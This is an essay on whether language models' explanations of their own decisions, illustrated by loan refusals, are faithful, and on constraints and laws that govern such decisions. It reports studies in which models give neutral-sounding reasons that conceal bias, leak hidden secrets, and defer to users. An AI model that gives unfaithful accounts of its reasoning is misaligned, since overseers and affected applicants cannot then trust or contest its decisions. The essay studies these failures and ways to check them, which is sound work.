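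In a discussion of *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a commenter accepts that honesty is probably the easiest course for today's models but doubts that this will last. A judge can easily verify an admission of a specific fault, but verifying a claim that nothing is wrong is as hard as checking the original work. For the loan officer, a claim that the postcode played no part is of the second kind, and testing it still means changing the postcode and running the model again.

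## Explaining a decision and constraining it

If the bank removes the applicant's postcode from every page before the model receives the file, nobody has to ask the model whether it used the postcode.

An explanation is a statement about a decision, so it can be false without changing the decision. If the officer discovers that "income too low" was not the real reason, the applicant still has no loan. A constraint makes some influences or outcomes impossible. Removing the postcode stops it from influencing the decision, and a program can block refusals for applicants above a published income. A constraint can hold even when the model's explanation is false, and a model that truthfully says it refused someone because of their postcode can still refuse the next applicant for the same reason.

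### Non-interference

Computer security has an exact definition of noninterference, which is that nothing one party does can affect what another later sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits it to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. The test is to delete the first party's actions from a sequence of actions and compare what the second party sees with and without them. This is ablation, except that the deletion must make no difference in any possible sequence, not just those somebody has tried.

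Rushby's definition assumes a machine that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's decisions can vary between runs, so a guarantee about them has to concern probabilities, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out. For a single decision, non-interference means:

P(decision = d, given a and x) = P(decision = d, given a′ and x)

Here a and a′ are two values of the protected item, such as two postcodes, x is the rest of the file, and d is a possible decision. The equation must hold for all values of a, a′, x and d. If the model approves a file in 70% of runs with one postcode and 65% with another, the postcode interferes with the decision. If the rate is 70% whichever postcode the file contains, the postcode doesn't interfere, even though the decision varies from run to run.

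Testing can show that non-interference fails, but only the system's design can guarantee that it holds. The officer would need roughly 1,400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 65%, and finding no difference would be weak evidence about the next applicant's file.

Rushby also stresses that non-interference specifies a policy but not a mechanism. A rule that specifies a mechanism, such as "delete the postcode field", can fail even when the bank follows it exactly. The bank could delete the field but leave the applicant's full address at the top of every letter.

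### Telling the model to ignore something

The easiest way to try to constrain a decision is to write an instruction such as "ignore the applicant's postcode" in the prompt, but this leaves the postcode in the input. *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that an application can describe in words which text the model should act on, but the model still computes each next word from all the text in its input.

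An item in a model's prompt can affect the output without appearing there, even when it is irrelevant to the request. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, gave the model unrelated requests, and discarded every response that contained the PIN or anything close to it. Using the probabilities of about 20 of the remaining responses, it identified the exact PIN among 10,000 candidates in 24 of 50 cases. An effect this small might never change a loan decision.

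Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on decisions. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each question came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and in a blinded version that mentioned neither. For each version, they calculated the logarithm of the odds of "yes" and compared it with the blinded version. A difference of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of approval to 79% or to 21%. The table gives the average size of the difference:

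| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy as well, and an instruction to use only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but all of them moved the answers further from those the models gave to blinded prompts, which left out race. Some of this movement may come from the wording of the instructions, since the blinded prompts apparently did not include them. The table is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't answer as if it didn't know someone's race than that an instruction increases the influence of race.

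An instruction can also work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. Earlier studies had found that anti-bias instructions almost eliminated race and gender bias when the prompt contained little else. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) kept such instructions but added ordinary details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black and female candidates. The models' reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds and did not reveal the bias.

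A model may even overstep a boundary that it can state correctly. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models write lines for game characters. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. The character who overhears them knows no Spanish, and a companion wants to know what they were saying. The model's input contains the sentence and a record of what the character can hear and understand. Each scene has a twin with a different object in a different place, which lets Zhang subtract lucky guesses:

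net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact

Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 66.7 percentage points for speech that the character couldn't understand and 72.2 for speech it couldn't hear. When Zhang asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the models answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. Counting only scenes where the model had answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points. The hidden facts affected choices as well as speech. In four of the models, changing the hidden fact shifted characters' choices between two places to search by 49 to 63 points.

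Most of the proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol's net use never exceeded 1 point in the main tests and Claude Opus 5.5's never exceeded 5.4, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 35.8. But Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the question together. A bank that tested its instruction with one template would therefore have to test it again after changing the template. Zhang suspects that models learned the habit from fiction, which often tells readers what a character failed to notice, so loan files may cause less trouble than stories.

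Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then saw two stories and picked the one that matched a given secret word. No story contained its secret word, but for five of the seven story-writing models, the second model picked correctly 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the word "violin", described a slender stringed instrument.

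Stronger instructions led to overcorrection. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to avoid every theme connected with "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and speeds off in his car. The guesser was right about Opus's stories only 25% of the time under this instruction, so the secrets were still influencing the stories, but in the opposite direction. Christian and Mazor saw a similar reversal when they asked GPT-4.1 to judge disputes between the user and someone else. It favoured the user by default, but favoured the other person when told not to side with the user. A model told to disregard an applicant's background could likewise end up penalising or favouring the applicant for it.

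Short jokes did not reveal the secret, because the models told the same few jokes whatever it was. A loan decision is even shorter, which limits how much of the file it can reveal. But when the model is close to the line between approving and refusing, a small influence is enough to change the outcome.

### Withholding it

Zhang also replaced each event a character could not perceive with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". Average net use across the 11 models fell from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still used permitted information as often as before. Asking models to filter the scene themselves worked less well, because they also removed information the character was allowed to use.

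A program, rather than the model, should remove the information that a decision is meant to ignore. Christian and Mazor let models redact a question and send it to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its redacted versions and Qwen in 78%. When the researchers supplied a properly blinded answer instead, neither model showed a significant bias for or against any group.

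Even then, the model making the final decision had seen the full question and could overrule its blinded copy. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 followed the blinded answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. To get non-interference, the bank would have to use the blinded copy's decision directly.

Some documents contain both information the model needs and information it should not have, such as a letter that confirms a loan applicant's salary and mentions their religion. Rushby studied policies for this kind of case, which let information pass from one part of a system to another only through an approved channel. One model could read the letter and return only a number, while a second model decides on the loan without seeing the letter. This limits what reaches the second model, but the letter could still influence the first model to return the wrong number.

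Garby and colleagues built a programming language for such arrangements. Every value has a label recording whether it is secret or untrusted, and a program can start a separate conversation with a model or clear the current one. They gave a computer-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies a form of non-interference that ignores what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. The proof depends on correct labels, so somebody still has to mark the postcode as protected wherever it appears.

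Their analysis of an earlier system shows how easily a leak can be missed. That system marked a variable as secret only when a step that depended on a secret changed it, so it missed variables that revealed the secret by staying the same. A bank could make this mistake if its software set "extra checks" to "no" on every file, changed it to "yes" for certain postcodes, and then deleted the postcodes. A remaining "no" would still reveal to the model that the applicant lives outside those postcodes.

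### What the rest of the file reveals

Withholding an item does not remove its proxies, which are other facts correlated with it. Suppose the bank deletes each applicant's ethnic group and approves all applicants from one postcode and no others. If 80% of one group and 20% of another live there, their approval rates differ by 60 percentage points. Yet the decisions satisfy non-interference exactly with respect to ethnic group, because changing only that field never changes a decision.

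Real proxies usually have a weaker effect on approval. If decisions depend on group only through the postcode, the difference is:

gap = (approval rate inside the postcode − approval rate outside) × (share of one group living inside − share of the other)

With approval rates of 60% inside and 40% outside, the gap would be 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points.

Models are good at inferring personal traits from indirect clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names or personal details, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore. Models identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, inferring ethnicity from languages alone and gender from hobbies and activities. The 18 models tested as recruiters tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men,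 though the qualifications were identical. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict did not consistently reduce these differences, and may have widened them with some models.

The details came from deliberate stereotypes, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. Gender was still easy to recover after the researchers removed personal details and gendered wording, but ethnicity was not. The bank therefore has to measure how much a proxy reveals in its own files.

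Karvonen and Marks tried to stop models from using such clues by editing their internal activity. They averaged the activity for texts that signalled each group, found the direction in which the averages differed, and moved the activity for each new résumé to the midpoint along that direction. Differences in interview rates between groups fell below 2.5% in every test, including one in which the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network. This method is closer to withholding the information from the model than to instructing the model to ignore it. But it requires access to the model's internals, and a low measured difference does not prove that the clues had no effect on the decisions.

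The bank can't delete every proxy, because income and employment history may also differ between groups and are the usual grounds for lending. Somebody has to decide which of these differences are acceptable. To detect a gap, the bank also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, so it may need to keep the field it hides from the model.

### Checking the result from outside

A program that checks the decision afterwards limits what can happen, whatever influenced the model. Suppose it allows a refusal only when income is below a published threshold. No applicant above the threshold can then be refused because of their postcode. Below it, the model might approve 50% of applicants from one postcode and 20% from another without breaking the rule. To prevent the postcode from influencing those decisions too, the bank would have to let the rule decide every case or withhold the postcode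 from the model.

A rule enforced from outside the model also covers only what it names. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had models play Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain other words. Gemma 3 4B's descriptions were valid 34.0% of the time when the forbidden words weren't mentioned, 91.2% when it was told to avoid them, and 98.5% when software blocked them as it wrote. Almost all the failures that remained under blocking used the target word itself, which the software didn't block. GPT-OSS-20B in its reasoning mode made this mistake often enough that blocking produced fewer valid descriptions (92.3%) than the instruction did (97.4%).

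For agents, the thing to check is usually an action, such as a payment. Many systems ask the agent to attach a reason, and it is tempting to let a good reason count in the action's favour. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, reject this on the ground that an explanation is not an authorisation. They have the agent state its intended action in fixed fields, such as the operation, amount and destination, and a server compares these with its own records. For amounts, the rule is:

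amount in the request ≤ amount the agent declared ≤ amount the server's record allows

An agent's claims can lead to stricter treatment but can never extend its authority. For example, an agent authorised to release up to £250,000 might declare an upper limit of £200,000 and request £180,000, which is consistent. If it instead declares a limit of £150,000, the server denies the £180,000 payment. If the agent reports high uncertainty, the server sends the request to a person.

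The server blocked all 96 serious contradictions that Zhu and Wang wrote to test it. This shows that the program follows its own rules, but it is weaker evidence of how the program would handle attacks they didn't think of. The check also does not establish why the agent chose the payment. An agent may declare whether a document influenced it, but the server does not rely on that declaration because there is no fact to check it against.

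*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes moving the decision out of the language model. The model would read the documents and fill in the variables of a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities. The network would then determine the conclusion. For a claim to a state benefit, the variables would always include employment, income, residency and contribution record. Experts would fix the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge a particular link in it.

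The record of such a decision would be faithful for the step from variables to outcome, because the network that people inspect is the one that made the decision. It would not cover the step from documents to variables, which Leonelli calls the most uncertain part of the design. If the model recorded occasional contract work as unemployment because of the claimant's foreign name, the network would apply its rules correctly to a wrong input. The design has not yet been tested.

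### Reasons that commit whoever gives them

When people explain a decision, the explanation can constrain their later decisions, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. An officer who refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income is then committed to refusing the next applicant whose debts exceed 40%, unless something outweighs that reason. This helps explain why some decision-makers, such as juries, give no reasons, since a bare verdict leaves them free in later cases.

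The commitment holds whether or not the reason caused the first decision. It makes the reason a justification, which shows why the decision is acceptable and which others can hold the officer to. Prediction tests measure whether a model's later decisions happen to fit its stated reasons, while a commitment gives people grounds to object when the decisions don't fit.

Giving a reason does not by itself commit a language model to applying that reason in later cases. The model normally has no record of what it wrote about earlier applicants, and it faces no consequences for contradicting it. In the study by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debts as disqualifying in one file and acceptable in another. An officer who did that would have to explain the difference. Including the model's earlier reasons in the next prompt could make it more consistent, but they would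 act as another instruction, with the same weaknesses as other instructions.

To make the model's stated reason binding, the bank would have to enforce it from outside the model. If the model refuses an applicant because their debts exceed 40% of income, software could store that limit as a provisional rule. If the model later approves an applicant at 45%, the software would hold the approval until an officer either reverses it or records a relevant difference, such as a guarantor. Later applicants with a guarantor could then rely on that exception. The reason must be specific enough to apply to other applicants, and "income too low" is not, because it leaves out the income threshold and the size of the loan.

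Enforcing reasons in this way is risky if they are unfaithful. The model may have refused the first applicant because of a postcode and produced the 40% figure because it sounded like a plausible reason for a bank to give. Storing the figure would turn an invented reason into lending policy, so a person with authority to set policy should consider it carefully and approve it first. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that AI could give overworked officials recommendations to rubber-stamp, along with reasons for them, and asks whether it is legal and moral to make justifications so easy. An officer who expects to be held to a reason has cause to consider it carefully, but has much less cause if a model can supply an equally fluent reason for the opposite decision.

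### What a constraint can't supply

Deciding loans by coin toss would satisfy non-interference for every item in the file, because the odds are the same whatever the applicant's postcode, religion or income, but the decisions would be bad. Excluding bad influences does not produce good judgement about the remaining information. An income threshold treats last year's low earnings the same whether they were due to parental leave or a failing business. A bank that wants to treat those cases differently needs a person or a model to read the letter that explains them.

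Excluding an influence also doesn't tell applicants why they were turned down. If the bank withheld an applicant's postcode, the applicant knows that the postcode made no difference, but anything else in the 300 pages could have affected the decision. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that giving people adequate reasons is a significant part of respecting their agency, and that public bodies compromise this when they rely on predictions that nobody can explain. Applicants who are told only that the bank ignored their religion don't learn what to correct in their file or improve before applying again.

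If a fixed rule determines a decision, the rule is also the reason for it. "Your income is £24,000 and the minimum is £30,000" is a faithful explanation because that comparison produced the refusal, and the applicant can check both numbers. The rule doesn't explain why the minimum is £30,000, though. A rule that only narrows the choice doesn't explain the final decision. If ten applicants meet every condition and the bank has money for only six, the conditions don't explain why the other four were refused, since the successful six met the same ones.

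## What laws on automated decisions require to be explained

A bank that removes the postcode from its data must still tell a refused applicant why. Several laws require an explanation, but they differ in what it must cover. An explanation can give the data used ("We used your payslips"), the logic ("We compare debts with income"), the cause of the refusal ("We refused because of your old default") or the justification ("People with defaults repay less often").

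Each of these laws puts its duties on businesses. None mentions statements by the model, so a model's explanation of its own decision matters legally only if it helps the business give a true answer. As of early December 2026, the EU's data protection rules and the US rules on refusing credit are in force. California's and Colorado's rules start on 1 January 2027, and most of the EU AI Act's duties for lending systems start in December 2027.

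### Data protection law in the EU

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Mondaq summarises it, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who faces such a decision can ask the business that controls the data for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

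The leading case on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic" is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer this information. A court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

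The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer could ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied" to personal data to reach a result such as a credit profile, as quoted by datenschutz notizen. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. If a business believes the information includes a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

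The Court held that handing over a complex formula would not be a sufficiently intelligible explanation. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the requirement as an explanation of procedure and principles instead of disclosure of the algorithm. This is closer to the judgment than Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary, which says businesses must provide detailed information on "data and formulas". The Court also suggested that a business might tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank could produce such a counterfactual by rerunning the model on an altered file.

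Because of the word "actually", a language model's general account of how lenders assess income would not meet the requirement, however clear, unless this system assessed this applicant that way. The bank could use the model's explanation of its decision as a first draft, but would need other evidence that it was true.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a loan decision may fall outside it if an officer reads the file and reaches an independent view. The Court narrowed this exclusion in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Mondaq explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so applying the judgment to a bank whose officers nearly always follow the bank's own model is an inference, though a natural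 one.

### The AI Act's explanation and logs

The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, sets extra duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system (the deployer) must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the article can apply when a person decides with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

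A bank can describe the system's role from its own procedures, for example by saying that the model recommended refusal and an officer approved the recommendation. The phrase "main elements of the decision" is harder to interpret. It could mean the findings that the bank relied on, or include whatever influenced the model's output. Only the second reading would require the bank to investigate those influences.

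The act's logging rules are for spotting risks and monitoring high-risk systems, and they don't give applicants a right to see the logs. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The articles don't expressly require a lending system to save the full prompt or the pages an agent opened, so a bank might keep a compliant log and still be unable to reconstruct a refusal.

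Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus are now in force and postpone the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. The logging articles are in those sections.

Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it isn't clear that the postponement covers it. But the provisions that make a lending system high-risk are postponed, and a bank could argue that until they apply, its system isn't high-risk and Article 86 doesn't cover it. An applicant who relied on the article in December 2026 therefore couldn't be sure that it applied.

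### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that denies a consumer credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing only the lender's internal standards, or saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, does not satisfy Regulation B.

Regulation B requires a lender to state what caused a decision against an applicant. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying what length would have been acceptable. It must name a principal factor even if the applicant can't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan.

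The commentary on Regulation B was written for scoring systems and loan officers, and a language model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Under the regulation, any method is "judgmental" unless it is a statistically sound credit scoring system. A model that reads a file and writes "refuse" would seem to be judgmental unless the bank has validated it as a scoring system. For judgmental systems, the commentary ties the reasons to factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision reviewed. A log of the model's input might show which factors it reviewed, but the lender must also say which were the principal reasons, and the log doesn't identify those.

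In a press release, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), the federal regulator, said that lenders had to explain the specific reasons for a refusal even when they relied on complex algorithms. The accompanying *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) applied this duty even to models so opaque that the lender itself couldn't accurately identify the reasons, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Cooley concluded in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that using such a model may break the law.

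The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that many of the documents the Bureau withdrew that month interpreted ECOA or Regulation B. The act and the regulation remain in place, and neither makes an exception for complex models. Cooley's conclusion is therefore still a reasonable reading of the law, but a lender can no longer rely on the circular as current guidance.

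The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) deals with AI and the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal. Its main point comes from the regulation's own appendix, which says that a lender doesn't meet its duty to give reasons by ticking the closest one on the form if that reason wasn't a factor it used. A language model could easily make this mistake by choosing "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" when that wasn't a factor in the decision.

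### California and Colorado

California's rules apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules cover a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision, so an officer who only clicks "confirm" wouldn't qualify.

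Under California's rules, people can ask a covered business for the system's purpose, how it processed their information, what it output and how the business used that output. This is mainly a right to know the data and logic involved. With some exceptions, the business must also let people opt out or appeal to a human. The rules may matter little for an ordinary household loan, because California's privacy act exempts personal information that banks collect under federal financial privacy law. Colorado's act covers some data that California's rules exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

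The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 AI act that had never taken effect. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about lending, employment, housing or several other matters. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to give the consumer:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it
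- instructions for requesting the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used
- an explanation of the right to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

The August draft of Colorado's rules, the Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires the deployer to give principal reasons, a requirement the act itself doesn't state. Under the draft, a deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons doesn't comply. A reference to internal policies is too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough. If a reason was an inference about the person, the deployer must identify both the inference and the data behind it.

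The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, and the act gives the attorney general until 1 January to adopt final rules. Under the act itself, the duties begin on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) treats that date as depending on the rules being finished in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

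Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm for employers, infers from the proposed rules that employers in Colorado won't be able to use a hiring tool if its vendor can't produce the principal reasons for an individual output. That follows from the August draft. A vendor could respond by having the model write reasons in a field labelled "principal reasons", but the draft requires accurate reasons, and this wouldn't ensure that they are accurate.

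In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the revised draft also presumes that a model materially influenced a person's decision if the model's output concerned the applicant, the person reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion.

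The objection is right about the logic, and the same gap appeared in Zhou and colleagues' tests of models that agreed with a user. However, a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. By Crenshaw's own account, the business can rebut it by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently considered substantial information. Unlike the applicant, the bank can create such evidence. Seyfarth infers that organisations may need to preserve proof of independent judgement. An officer could provide some by recording a provisional decision before seeing the model's.

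Colorado's act excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If a model condenses the 300-page file to two pages and leaves out the letter explaining the default, the summary could determine the outcome, yet the act might not require the bank to disclose anything.

A lender that sends a federal ECOA notice complies with Colorado's disclosure rules if the notice also contains what Colorado requires. In the draft's example of a refused personal loan, the lender adds information about the system and the consumer's rights.

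### The duties compared

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks for | Could a self-explanation meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The business controlling the data, to the person affected | In force | Data and the logic applied | Only with evidence that it is true |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the person affected | Uncertain | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Not for the role; perhaps for the main elements, if checked |
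| AI Act, logging | Providers and deployers, mainly for oversight | From 2 December 2027 | Records of events | No |
| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | In force | Causes, as specific principal reasons | Only if the reasons are accurate |
| California's rules | Covered businesses, to consumers who ask | From 1 January 2027 | Data, logic, the output and its use | Not alone |
| Colorado's act | The deployer, to the consumer | From 1 January 2027 | Data sources and the system's role | No |
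| Colorado's August draft rules | The deployer, to the consumer | Not final | Causes, as specific principal reasons | Only if the reasons are accurate |

None of these duties requires the lender to show that its criteria are good, so a lender can explain a refusal fully and accurately and still have refused for a bad reason. Other rules, including ECOA's own ban on discrimination, prohibit some bad criteria.

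The distinction also appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's revised draft. Thornhill separates the factors that generated a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. If a bank's policy is to follow the model, its reason for refusing an applicant is the model's output. That reason is true, but it tells the applicant no more than "you failed our score", which is already insufficient under Regulation B.

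Thornhill also asks for more detail than "employment information". If an applicant were told that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience and that it required twelve, they could dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement. Neither Regulation B nor the August draft clearly requires this much detail, since both allow an explanation that names a factor without giving the threshold.

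### A refused loan

Suppose the bank lends in the United States and its model refuses an applicant after reading the 300-page file. The model writes that the applicant's income is too low for the loan and that the applicant has been in the job for only eight months. It doesn't mention the old default on page 212. The bank now has to name the principal reasons for the refusal.

The model's explanation proves only what the model wrote. An officer can confirm from the file that the income is $48,000 and the job is recent, but not that these facts were the reasons for the decision. If the bank copies the explanation into the notice without further evidence, it is relying on the model to have included everything important.

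If the bank put the applicant's whole file in the prompt, the log can't rule out anything in the file as a reason for the decision. If the log shows that an agent never received any text about the applicant's job, the bank should not cite length of employment as a reason. The log is more useful for answering the other questions under Colorado's law, because it can show which version of the model the bank used and which documents the model received.

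**Reruns.** The bank can change one fact wherever it appears in the file and run the same version of the model again with the same instructions. Suppose it runs four versions 20 times each and gets these invented results:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Income of $60,000 instead of $48,000 | 16 |
| Four years in the job instead of eight months | 17 |
| Clean payment record instead of the default | 3 |

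The bank would have good evidence that the default was a principal reason, and that a notice citing only income and employment would be inaccurate. The 80 runs would use about 9.6 million tokens, which is reasonable for a disputed case but a lot to use on every refusal.

The result depends on which changes the bank chose to test. An income of $90,000 might also have reversed the decision, so the bank should set its comparison values in advance, perhaps at typical figures for applicants it approves. The bank would also miss any factor that nobody thought to test.

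If low income and the default were each enough for a refusal, refusals would fall only if the bank corrected both together. The bank can't tell the applicant that there was no reason just because correcting either one alone made no difference. "Principal reason" in Regulation B would plausibly cover both, so the legal term is somewhat broader than influence.

**A fixed scoring rule.** Now suppose that a published points system makes the decision and that applicants need 200 points. The commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed. Another uses the average of all applicants. With invented numbers:

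| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 25 | 70 | 45 | 55 | 30 |
| Debts | 32 | 52 | 20 | 64 | 32 |
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Time in job | 38 | 35 | None | 36 | None |
| Total | 135 | 202 | | 205 | |

Both methods select payment record and debts, but in a different order. The bank can prove that these factors lowered the score, and anyone with the table can repeat the sum. Even in this case, the law leaves some choice about which true reasons to list first.

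Crenshaw asks Colorado to confirm that the act doesn't cover tools that apply thresholds set by people, arguing that these tools exercise no discretion. That would reduce the burden on businesses, but it would also exempt the decisions that are easiest to explain truthfully from the act's disclosure duties.

The bank can use the points table this way only if the points determined the decision. If the language model refused the loan and the bank then ran the scoring rule to find acceptable reasons, the notice would describe a decision the bank never made. A model could still read the file and fill in the facts the rule needs, as in Leonelli's design. The officer would then have four entries to check against the documents, and one check would be whether the default on page 212 belongs to this applicant.

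## Whether explanations that may be unfaithful are worth requiring

When a bank tells a refused applicant "your income was too low", that may be the cause of the refusal or only a reason consistent with the applicant's file. People disagree about whether the applicant is better off with a reason that may not be the real one than with no reason.

### Insincere explanations

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that reasons of this kind often do harm. They wrote about programs such as LIME, which explain one decision of an opaque model by fitting a simple formula to what the model does in similar cases. They call these explanations "insincere-by-design" because the formula must match the decision but doesn't have to resemble the process that produced it.

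In Babic and Cohen's analogy, a judge denies a defendant parole, and the defendant asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and says that the missing diploma was the reason. On other days, the judge has released people without one. The defendant may work for a diploma that makes no difference, and lawyers challenging the judge may attack the wrong practice. Babic and Cohen would rather the clerk admitted not knowing the reason and said that the decision was defensible on several grounds.

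The analogy is a little unfair to LIME, which changes the inputs and records how the model's output responds. A clerk who could do the same would have had the judge rehear the case with a diploma in the file, and would have discovered the coincidence. The analogy fits a language model's self-explanation better, because the model has the file and its decision in its input and writes a reason that suits both, usually without testing whether the decision would change. Even so, self-explanations are better than the clerk's reasons, since they helped observers predict decisions on similar cases in Mayne and colleagues' tests. An applicant who acts on one has some evidence for it, but can't tell from the letter whether it is right in their case.

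Babic and Cohen propose using models simple enough that the rule they follow is itself the explanation, and accepting some loss of accuracy where necessary. A published points table is simple enough, but it can't take into account what an applicant writes in a letter.

### Justification instead of explanation

Others think we shouldn't ask for the cause of a decision. Babic and Cohen discuss a lending example from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. She argues that a bank can give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that is true of their file, such as a low credit score, even if the bank doesn't know what led its model to refuse. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. On Hadfield's view, the bank owes the applicant only a normative reason.

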